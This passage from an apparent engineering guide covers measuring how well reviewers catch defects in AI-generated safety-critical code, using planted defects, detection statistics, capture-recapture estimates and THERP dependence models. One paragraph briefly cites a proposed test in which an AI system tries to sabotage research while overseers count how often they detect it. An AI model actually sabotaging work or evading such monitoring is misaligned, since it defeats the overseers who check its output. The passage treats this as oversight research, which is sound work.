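The planted defects should resemble those that the project's AI system produces. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 470 public repositories by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. AI systems created 1.7 times as many bugs as people overall, but people made more typing errors. Planted typing errors would therefore test reviewers on mistakes that are more typical of people. Bodkin and colleagues mention incomplete implementations and misunderstood requirements among the risks of AI-written work.

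The best source of defects to plant is the project's own history. Whenever a test or a reviewer catches a fault in generated code, the team can keep the faulty version and plant it in a later review. Two such faults have already come from the wheel-speed module, and the table adds two plausible ones.

| Defect | Automatic check that finds it | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No check for a frozen sensor | Send 80.00 km/h five times; the function accepts the fifth | Could injure someone |
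| One counter shared by four wheels | Freeze one sensor while the other three vary; the function keeps accepting it | Could injure someone |
| `previous` holds the last accepted reading | Restore good readings 10 km/h lower after a short fault; the function rejects them all | Serious |
| `<` in place of `<=` in the last line | Send 80.00, then 85.00 km/h; the function rejects the second | Minor |

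The middle column follows a method from *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), an experiment on AI coding agents that used 30 realistic pull requests in copies of ten open-source projects. Planted defects were in 25 of the pull requests, and the other five were clean. Before opening each pull request, the researchers wrote an automatic check for each defect and confirmed that it found the defect in the changed code but not in the original. They put defects in the same pull request in separate files so that one edit couldn't fix two by accident.

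### Planting, scoring and removing them

Someone outside the review team, perhaps in the quality department, takes a real change due for review and plants a defect in a copy of it. The reviewer receives the copy through the usual tool, with the usual AI label and a typical description. Reviewers should know that defects are planted, but not when or where.

A planted omission takes some care to disguise. An empty row for the third requirement in the developer's record would reveal the fault, so the person planting it fills the row with a plausible wrong answer that an assistant might give. They also leave out any test that would fail. The result then measures only how well the reviewer reads, which is what the team's claim about human review depends on.

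Before the review starts, the team should decide what counts as finding the defect. Rejecting the change because of a badly named variable does not count. The team should also record separately any case where a reviewer notices the defect but approves the change anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong corrections. In one setting, one model accepted 28 wrong corrections, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A human reviewer who does the same may believe that the requirement does not apply, which calls for clearer requirements. A reviewer who missed the defect needs a better way of searching.

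A reviewer's score should also include their decisions on changes without defects. Research on baggage screening, such as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, sorts decisions into four outcomes, because a screener can be right or wrong about a harmless bag as well as a dangerous one. A reviewer who objects to nine out of ten correct changes will find most planted defects, but colleagues will soon stop taking the objections seriously.

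A planted defect must never reach the product, and relying on someone to remember it would be reckless. Several barriers can work together:

1. The faulty copy sits on a branch that the release process cannot read.
2. The tool blocks the merge of a planted change even if the reviewer approves it.
3. A register lists every planted defect with its automatic check, and someone other than the person who planted it confirms the removal.
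4. The release build runs all the checks in the register and stops if any of them finds its defect.

After the reviewer records a decision, the tool reveals the defect and presents the original change for a proper review. The team keeps records of planted changes separate from the verification records so that an assessor does not mistake a staged review for a real one.

### What the numbers can support

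If reviewers find 42 of 60 planted defects, the measured rate is 70%. Another 60 defects of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure, so the team needs an interval around it. Wilson's method, which works well for proportions, gives the limits as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of planted defects and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 60, the limits are about 57% and 80%. The reviewers may therefore be missing anything from one defect in five to more than two in five.

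A single rate can also hide the result that matters most. The next table splits the same 42 findings by severity, with invented figures.

| Severity | Planted | Found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could injure someone | 20 | 9 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| Serious | 25 | 19 | 76% | 57% to 89% |
| Minor | 15 | 14 | 93% | 70% to 99% |
| All | 60 | 42 | 70% | 57% to 80% |

These reviewers are good at finding the least serious defects. A weighted average would hide this again, so the team should report results for each severity grade separately and plant more defects that could injure someone.

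To claim a minimum rate, a team can work backwards. If reviewers truly find 90% of defects, the chance that they find all *n* planted ones is 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 defects and 4.7% for 29. A team whose reviewers find 29 out of 29 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%, because a lower rate would produce such a run less than one time in 20. The same reasoning for 99% requires 299 defects without a miss. Allowing a miss or two raises the number needed:

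| Rate claimed with 95% confidence | No miss | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team has to choose the number of defects and the permitted misses in advance. If it plants 29, sees a miss and then keeps planting until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Good reviewers can also fail the test. Reviewers who find 95% of defects have only a 23% chance of finding 29 out of 29, so a team that wants to claim a 90% detection rate should plan for the larger samples.

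All of these figures assume 60 separate defects, each shown to one reviewer. If the team shows 12 defects to five reviewers each, it still gets 60 results, but most of the five will miss a hard defect. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between results on the same defect, the 60 results carry about as much information as 27 independent ones (60 / (1 + 4 × 0.3)), and the interval around 70% widens to 51–84%.

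The team has to repeat the measurement, as reviewers, workloads and AI models change. It should not conclude much from small changes, since a rise from 42 to 48 out of 60 in the next quarter could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2). Pooling four quarters at 70% gives 168 out of 240 and narrows the interval to 64–75%, provided that nothing important changed during the year. After the team adopts a new model or a coding agent, it should start a new count, because the old one came from reviewers facing different faults.

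### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Planted defects can also indicate how many real ones remain. Mills proposed this in 1972 for testing, and Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the 219 are 73% of the real faults, so the software had 300 and 81 remain.

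Capture-recapture does without planting. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. In code review, two people search the same code separately and the team compares their lists. Suppose that one finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all defects, the 15 must be half of the total, which is therefore 30. In general,

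*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and *m* is the number that both found. Together the two found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so an estimated five are still in the code.

The estimate depends on every defect being equally easy to find. Suppose the code also omits 12 requirements, and neither reviewer could notice the omissions. The reviewers would still list 20 and 15 defects, with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 30, but the code would contain 42 defects, 17 of them unfound.

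The same thing happens to a lesser degree when some faults are merely harder to find. Suppose there are 40 faults, half easy and half hard, and two reviewers each find 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 24 faults, and 18 of those are found by both. The formula estimates a total of 24 × 24 / 18 = 32. Together the reviewers found 30, so the team would expect two more when ten remain.

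Experiments show the same bias. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested estimation methods on inspections by NASA professionals of requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low. No method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, even the better method's estimates were typically 27% too low. They recommend the jackknife method, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimation and propose correcting it with experience from earlier inspections. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*,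 found that such a correction improved the estimates for C code. A team that plants defects could calculate the correction from its own reviewers' results.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, are more optimistic about pairs of inspectors. They simulated inspections of code with 30 defects and tested whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's formula, which adjusts for small numbers and gives 29.5 in the first example, did better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. However, their thresholds were modest, at 57% and 70% of defects found. In the example with 40 faults, the pair appears to have found 30 of 32 (94%) but actually found 75%, so a project that requires 90% would pass the code.

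The estimate of remaining faults falls further if both reviewers have read the same AI-written summary, so the lists must include only findings each reviewer saved before reading it. Using an AI system as one of the reviewers does not guarantee independence either. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that AI authors and reviewers may share weaknesses when they rely on related models or training sources. A high estimate is a good reason to review the code again, but a low one is weak evidence that few faults remain.

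### Objections to planting defects

Planted faults may be unlike real ones. Briand and colleagues cite a warning by Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find, and the airport scores suggest the same. It helps to reuse the AI system's own faults, much as the NASA experiments put back defects found later in development. But a team can only reuse faults that somebody found, and the subtlest may be missing. The share of planted faults that reviewers catch is therefore probably higher than the share of real faults they catch. To estimate the difference, a team can count the real faults that reviewers catch and those that later testing finds in approved code. If reviewers caught ten and testing found another ten, reviewers caught at most 50% of the real faults, so a planted rate of 70% is too high.

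Reviewers who know they are being tested may also take more care than usual. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a related test, in which an AI system tries to sabotage research and the organisation counts how often it detects the sabotage, but acknowledges that a controlled experiment does not quite measure the oversight achieved in real work. The best solution is to plant defects in the normal review queue continuously. If reviewers are more careful because any change might contain a planted defect, they are also more careful with real changes, though the measured rate then holds only while the planting continues. The method works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted changes. The team can check by occasionally asking them to guess which of the past month's changes were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the planted changes should be made harder to recognise.

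Planting defects takes a manageable amount of time. Suppose the four reviewers from the earlier example, who together spend 32 hours a week on review, receive five planted defects a week between them for 12 weeks. If each affected change takes an extra half hour to review again, the 60 defects take 30 of their 384 hours, or about 8%. Preparing each defect might take someone else an hour. A project that can't spare this time could spread the 60 defects over a year, but it would notice a decline later.

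The effect on trust is harder to calculate. People resent being tricked by colleagues, and if a manager uses the results to rank reviewers, they will soon start warning each other about planted defects. The samples are also probably too small for a fair ranking. In this example each person sees 15 planted defects in a quarter, far fewer than the 214 images it took to judge a screener fairly, although the number for code reviewers could differ because it depends on how much their ability varies. The team should agree on the scheme beforehand, publish only the combined rate, and show each reviewer their own misses in private. It should also tell the developer whose name is on the change, who would otherwise be blamed for a defect that someone else planted.

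## Deciding how much verification credit the review earns

Verification credit is how much a safety argument can rely on a particular check. A team that has measured how many planted defects its reviewers find still has to decide how much credit that rate justifies. This depends on how many defects reach the reviewers, how many they miss, and whether a later check would catch those.

### Counting the escaped defects

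Suppose the AI-written code for one release of an ASIL D module reaches review with 40 defects that could injure someone. If reviewers find 60% of them, 16 escape. In the invented results of the previous section, reviewers found only 45% of defects this serious, and at that rate 22 escape. The 95% interval around the 45% ran from 26% to 66%, so 14 to 30 defects could escape. Planted defects are probably easier to find than real ones, so a cautious team would plan for 30.

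The figure of 40 is also an assumption. A team can get a minimum by adding up the defects that reviewers, testers and users found in earlier releases, but it can't count the ones nobody found. A better code generator would lower the number, though reviewers tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare.

### What a second reviewer adds

If a second reviewer also finds 45% and misses defects independently of the first, 55% of the 22 remain, or about 12. Independence is a strong assumption. Nuclear engineers have a standard method for relaxing it, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which estimates how often people make mistakes in a sequence of tasks and how often somebody catches them. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out for the American nuclear regulator in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (NUREG/CR-1278).

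The handbook estimates the probability that a checker will miss another person's error. These estimates are for power plant work such as setting valves and reading displays, and Swain and Guttmann consider them adequate for comparing arrangements within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants. For code review, a team should use the miss rate it measured with planted defects and take from THERP only the method for combining two checks.

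That method has five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of one formula:

*P* = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*

Here *k* is the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate, *d* is the degree of dependence, and *P* is the chance that the second reviewer misses a defect the first missed. The table applies the formula to the 22 defects, with *k* = 0.55.

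| Dependence | *d* | Handbook formula | *P* | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | 55% | 12 |
| Low | 5% | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 57% | 13 |
| Moderate | 14% | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 61% | 14 |
| High | 50% | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 77.5% | 17 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 | 100% | 22 |

Under high dependence, the second reviewer removes five defects instead of ten. The pair then leaves 17 defects, slightly more than the 16 that one reviewer with a 60% detection rate would leave. A team with extra review time may therefore gain more by improving the first review than by adding another of the same kind.

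The percentages in the second column have a weak basis. Swain and Guttmann tried two other scales and rejected them because the error rates looked too low or too high. They then chose values that gave believable answers for power plants and called them interim. Yang and Park note that analysts have used the formulas unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park's estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, with at most 16 trials per pair. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer model in 2021 that covers how one person's failure changes the conditions for the next action.

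A team can estimate *d* for its own reviewers by rearranging the formula:

*d* = (*P* − *k*) / (1 − *k*)

Suppose two reviewers separately check code with the same 40 planted defects, and each misses 22. If the second misses 17 of the 22 that the first missed, *P* is 17/22, or 77%, and *d* is about 49%. If the second misses only 14 of them, *d* is about 19%. The estimate is rough with so few defects, but it comes from code reviewers.

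Reviewers' misses can be dependent even when the reviewers don't influence each other. In the earlier example with easy and hard defects, the two reviewers never spoke, and each missed 40% of the defects overall. But the second missed 62.5% of the defects the first had missed, which gives a *d* of 37.5%.

Contact between reviewers can raise it further. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018), consultants who advise on second-person checks in hazardous industries, found widespread confidence in the practice and little evidence that it works. At one British nuclear operator, two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Staff assumed that someone else would spot any errors, and some were reluctant to challenge a senior colleague. Watson and Sides also say that the first person's information can give the second a false expectation of what they will see.

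### When the tests repeat the reviewer's mistake

Tests usually follow the review, and teams tend to treat them as a separate barrier. If tests expose 80% of the 22 escaped defects, about four remain. But if eight of the 22 come from an ambiguous requirement that the test author misread in the same way as the reviewer, the tests expose 80% of the other 14 and none of the eight, which leaves about 11. A further set of equally good tests based on the same misreading would reduce the total to about nine, and no number of such tests would bring it below eight.

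Swain and Guttmann similarly warn that a person who fills in a tax form and later checks it will probably interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way each time, so they recommend assuming high or complete dependence between the two steps. Their example of a technician who adjusts three instruments shows the size of the effect. If mistakes on the instruments were independent, each with a one in 100 chance, all three would be wrong about once in a million jobs. But the technician first sets up the test equipment, and a mistake there affects all three. Even with a 90% chance that the second unexpected adjustment makes the technician suspicious, they estimate that all three end up wrong about once in 1,000 jobs.

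In the wheel-speed module, the ambiguous phrase is "the previous one". Suppose the AI system, the reviewer and the test author all take it to mean the last accepted reading. The test author writes a test in which the sensor reads 80 km/h, fails briefly and then reads 70 km/h, and the function is expected to reject the 70 km/h reading. The faulty function passes. If a developer later corrects the function, the test fails, and the developer may conclude that the correction was wrong.

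To catch such a fault, a team needs a check that doesn't start from the same sentence. The person who wrote the requirement can say which meaning they intended. Engineers can also interrupt a sensor's signal on a test bench while the wheel slows and see whether the controller recovers when the signal returns. They can recognise a failure to recover without interpreting "the previous one".

AI reviewers can also share a misreading. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI systems on changes to real projects in which people had later confirmed a bug. In one change to Selenium, a browser automation tool, a code comment and the change description both stated the intended behavior. The code didn't implement it, but every model accepted the faulty condition. A human reviewer who trusted the same description would probably have made the same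 mistake, and adding an AI reviewer would not have caught it.

### Human review as the decisive check

People who agree that review is imperfect still draw opposite conclusions about its role. Some want a person to examine every change. Newman and colleagues report that OWASP, a software security non-profit, and Debian, which makes a widely used version of Linux, require human review of all changes, citing security and the need for someone to be responsible.

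The case for relying on human review in safety-critical work is better than the figures for ordinary code review suggest. An inspector who starts from the requirements can notice a missing check that nobody thought to test. Reading also covers every branch of a function, not just the conditions a test author chose. The highest detection rates in the research come from Fagan's inspections, and a safety-critical project already has the written requirements that most experiments lacked. If the project produces a few hundred lines of high-grade code a week, four reviewers can inspect all of it.

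Fagan's rates were probably too high, though, and his teams could question a human author. Experiments with known defects gave much lower rates. Even a 90% rate would leave four of the 40 defects in the code, so review can be decisive only if very few defects reach it or a later check catches the rest. Treating review as decisive is plausible for a small module if its reviewers have proved that they find omissions, which a team's long habit of relying on review doesn't show.

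### People for intent, machines for code

Others think people should judge whether the requirements are right, the change serves its purpose and the design is sound, and leave line-by-line checking to tests, static analysis and AI reviewers. In Newman's survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had already shifted towards concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said this was partly because AI tools remove many small faults, but also because the volume of code leaves them little choice.

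The argument rests on a division of labour. Machine checks run on every change and don't tire, but no tool can decide whether 5 km/h is the right limit for a jump in wheel speed. The results of Yang and colleagues give this some support. Compared with AI reviewers, human reviewers had about 2.7 times the odds of catching maintainability problems, but a little under half the odds of catching severe bugs. The method makes human reviewers look worse at severe bugs, though. The researchers counted a bug as caught by people if a reviewer had raised it before the merge, and as missed if it surfaced later, and people are more likely to report a severe bug after release than a clumsy piece of code.

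A clean division is also hard because checking code like the wheel-speed function requires comparing it with its intent. A reviewer who approved the requirement for frozen sensors but never read the code would not know that the function ignored it. Machine checks have to cover that gap, but reviewers report that AI tools often miss important issues. In the same survey, 54% of respondents who answered the question said AI comments did so at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient because they had relied on AI.

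The only direct experience from safety-critical software is small. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes a coding assistant at AUMOVIO, a German car parts supplier, with three tools that generate a function, edit it and check it against the company's rules. The assistant's prompts include the full text of the function's requirements. Developers can run the check themselves on any code, because the researchers argue that an agent is badly placed to judge whether its own output needs scrutiny.

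Nine developers volunteered to use the assistant on their own production projects for two weeks and then answered a survey. When they chose their most-used tool, checking received four selections, and generating and editing received three each. Some ran the checking tool on code that people had written. One developer said that the generated code always conformed to the rules, five said it did most of the time, two sometimes and one never. The researchers did not record how often developers used the assistant or how much generated code went into a product. Six of the eight researchers worked for Amazon's cloud business, whose services host the assistant.

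In a separate and more useful comparison of 822 functions, AUMOVIO's own C code broke the coding rules 2.45 times per function, while code from the best version of the assistant broke them 1.22 times. The generated code was not necessarily safer. It repeated protective checks, such as testing whether a pointer is valid, inside every function. The company's engineers often left these out because the calling code had already made them unnecessary. The checking program searches for patterns of text and cannot detect this, so it counted the omissions as violations. The extra checks also take up memory and complicate timing analysis.

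Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend rule checkers as a fast filter and say that qualified engineers must review everything the assistant produces. In their pilot, they did not compile the functions, run tests or compare the functions with their requirements. A rule checker would probably accept the wheel-speed function, since every line in it is well formed. The pilot therefore supports giving developers an independent way to check code, but offers no evidence that machine checks can replace a person who compares the code with its requirements.

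### No human review of code

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has gone furthest in rejecting human review. It instructs its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", a rule Newman and colleagues quote as the clearest statement of this position. Some researchers have also announced the end of code review.

The rule against human review has several points in its favor. If reviewers find 45% of serious defects and tire as the volume grows, their approval adds confidence faster than it removes faults. A team that forbids human review can't rely on somebody noticing a problem, so it has to build checks that work without a human reviewer. AI reviewers are also improving quickly and cost little. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best result rose from 47.7% of bugs found with a model released in February 2026 to 71.9% with one released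 in July. Reviews with the July model cost about $3 per change and took about ten minutes.

The benchmark contains 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private projects at one company. Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards. Each AI reviewer received the project and the description of the change without being told that there was a bug, and ranked its findings by severity. The main reported rate is the share of bugs that appeared among the first five findings.

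| Best AI reviewer on open-source projects | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Bugs that people caught before the merge | 79.6% |
| Bugs that people found after the merge | 64.2% |
| Average | 71.9% |

The 64.2% figure is the relevant one for a team that runs an AI reviewer after its own people, since those bugs had already got past the original reviewers. Even that is probably too high for a large private codebase, where results fell by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone. Large changes and bug fixes were also harder for the AI reviewers. They opened the file with the defect in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, and they rarely ran the code.

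Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs and that people and the best AI reviewer together catch 82.1%. They chose half of the bugs from those that people had caught, which fixes the first figure at 50%. The second is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the AI reviewer caught. Neither figure is a measured detection rate, so a team should not copy either one into a safety argument.

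They conclude that current AI systems can review code without people only when a change is narrow and its consequences are minor. For consequential changes, they recommend that an accountable person keep the final decision. The projects were not safety-critical, and newer models may do better. But a better score would not be enough for a brake controller. The team would also have to show that the AI reviewer doesn't share the generator's blind spots, and under DO-178C a tool that replaces human verification generally needs qualification itself. StrongDM's rule may suit software whose owner can undo a bad change within the hour, but in a safety-critical project it would remove a check before the team had shown that anything else did the same job.

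### A decision procedure

None of the three approaches fits a whole project, because review can be good at finding one kind of failure and useless for another. A team can answer the following questions for each kind of failure in its claim.

1. Does an automatic check reliably find this failure? If so, the team claims credit for that check and none for the review.
2. Did the review take place as the claim describes it? The reviewer must be independent of whoever instructed the generator, work from the approved requirements, save their findings before seeing any AI comments and stay within the reading limit. If any of these is missing, the review earns no credit.
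3. Has the team measured the detection rate for defects of this kind and severity, with its present reviewers, workload and AI model? If not, the review earns no credit.
4. Can the team say with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%? If not, the review counts as one layer among several, and the team credits it with the lower limit of the measured interval.
5. Would another check still find the failure if the reviewer had misread the requirement? If so, the review may support TD1, the highest error-detection class under ISO 26262. If not, it remains one layer.

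The 90% in the fourth question is a suggestion, since none of the standards sets a figure. To demonstrate it, a review has to catch 29 planted defects without a miss, which a project can do in a quarter. The 90% figure is also the reason for the fifth question. A review that finds 90% of 40 defects misses four, and tests that independently expose 80% of those leave fewer than one on average. Without the tests, the claim would depend on the review alone, and four serious defects would still be in the code.

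A team that counts the review as one layer can still reach TD1, because ZVEI's route to that class combines reviews, tests and static analysis. Strong tests can make up for a modest review, but the team then has to show that the tests are strong and don't depend on the same reading of the requirements.

For the wheel-speed module, with the invented results from the previous section, the answers might be:

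| Failure | Evidence about the review | Other check | Credit for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check for a frozen sensor | 9 of 20 defects of this severity found | A second engineer's test with five identical readings | One layer, at 26% |
| `<` in place of `<=` | 14 of 15 minor defects found | A test with a change of exactly 5 km/h | One layer, at 70% |
| Wrong meaning of "the previous one" | None | Tests based on the same wording | None until the author of the requirement settles the meaning |
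| An interrupt changes a reading during a calculation | The claim excludes it | Static analysis and tests on the target hardware | None |

In the second row, 15 planted defects are too few to support a claim of 90%.

If the review earns no credit, the team has to justify its use of the generator with other checks or qualify the generator. In an aircraft project, the standard's review objectives still apply. A team that failed the second question because its agents produced too much code can regain credit on the next release by slowing the agents down and reviewing the code properly.

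### What an uncredited review still provides

A project can have good reasons to keep reviewing code even when the review earns no verification credit. Someone has to be able to answer for a change after an accident, and a person who read the change and asked questions about it can do that better than one who approved it without reading it. This accountability depends little on the share of defects the review catches, but it does require that the reviewer had the time and authority to refuse the change.

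Reviewers also ask questions that the tests don't cover. Someone who knows braking systems may wonder what the controller should do when two sensors freeze at once, and discover that nobody wrote a requirement for it. Adding the requirement is the right response, and it lets the tests cover the case too. In Newman's survey, 56% of developers said they now spent more effort verifying that a change solved the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

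Reading code also keeps people familiar with the product. One of Newman's interviewees called review the main way to know what was happening in the product, and was therefore reluctant to hand review to an agent. Software for cars and medical devices can stay in use for many years, and a team that has never read the code will struggle when a fault appears in the field.

An uncredited review can be shorter. The reviewer might spend half an hour discussing the purpose of the change, the unusual conditions and the parts that neither of them understands with the developer, without trying to check every line. The team should record this as a discussion of intent and keep that record separate from the verification records, because an assessor who finds a signature there will reasonably assume that someone checked the code.
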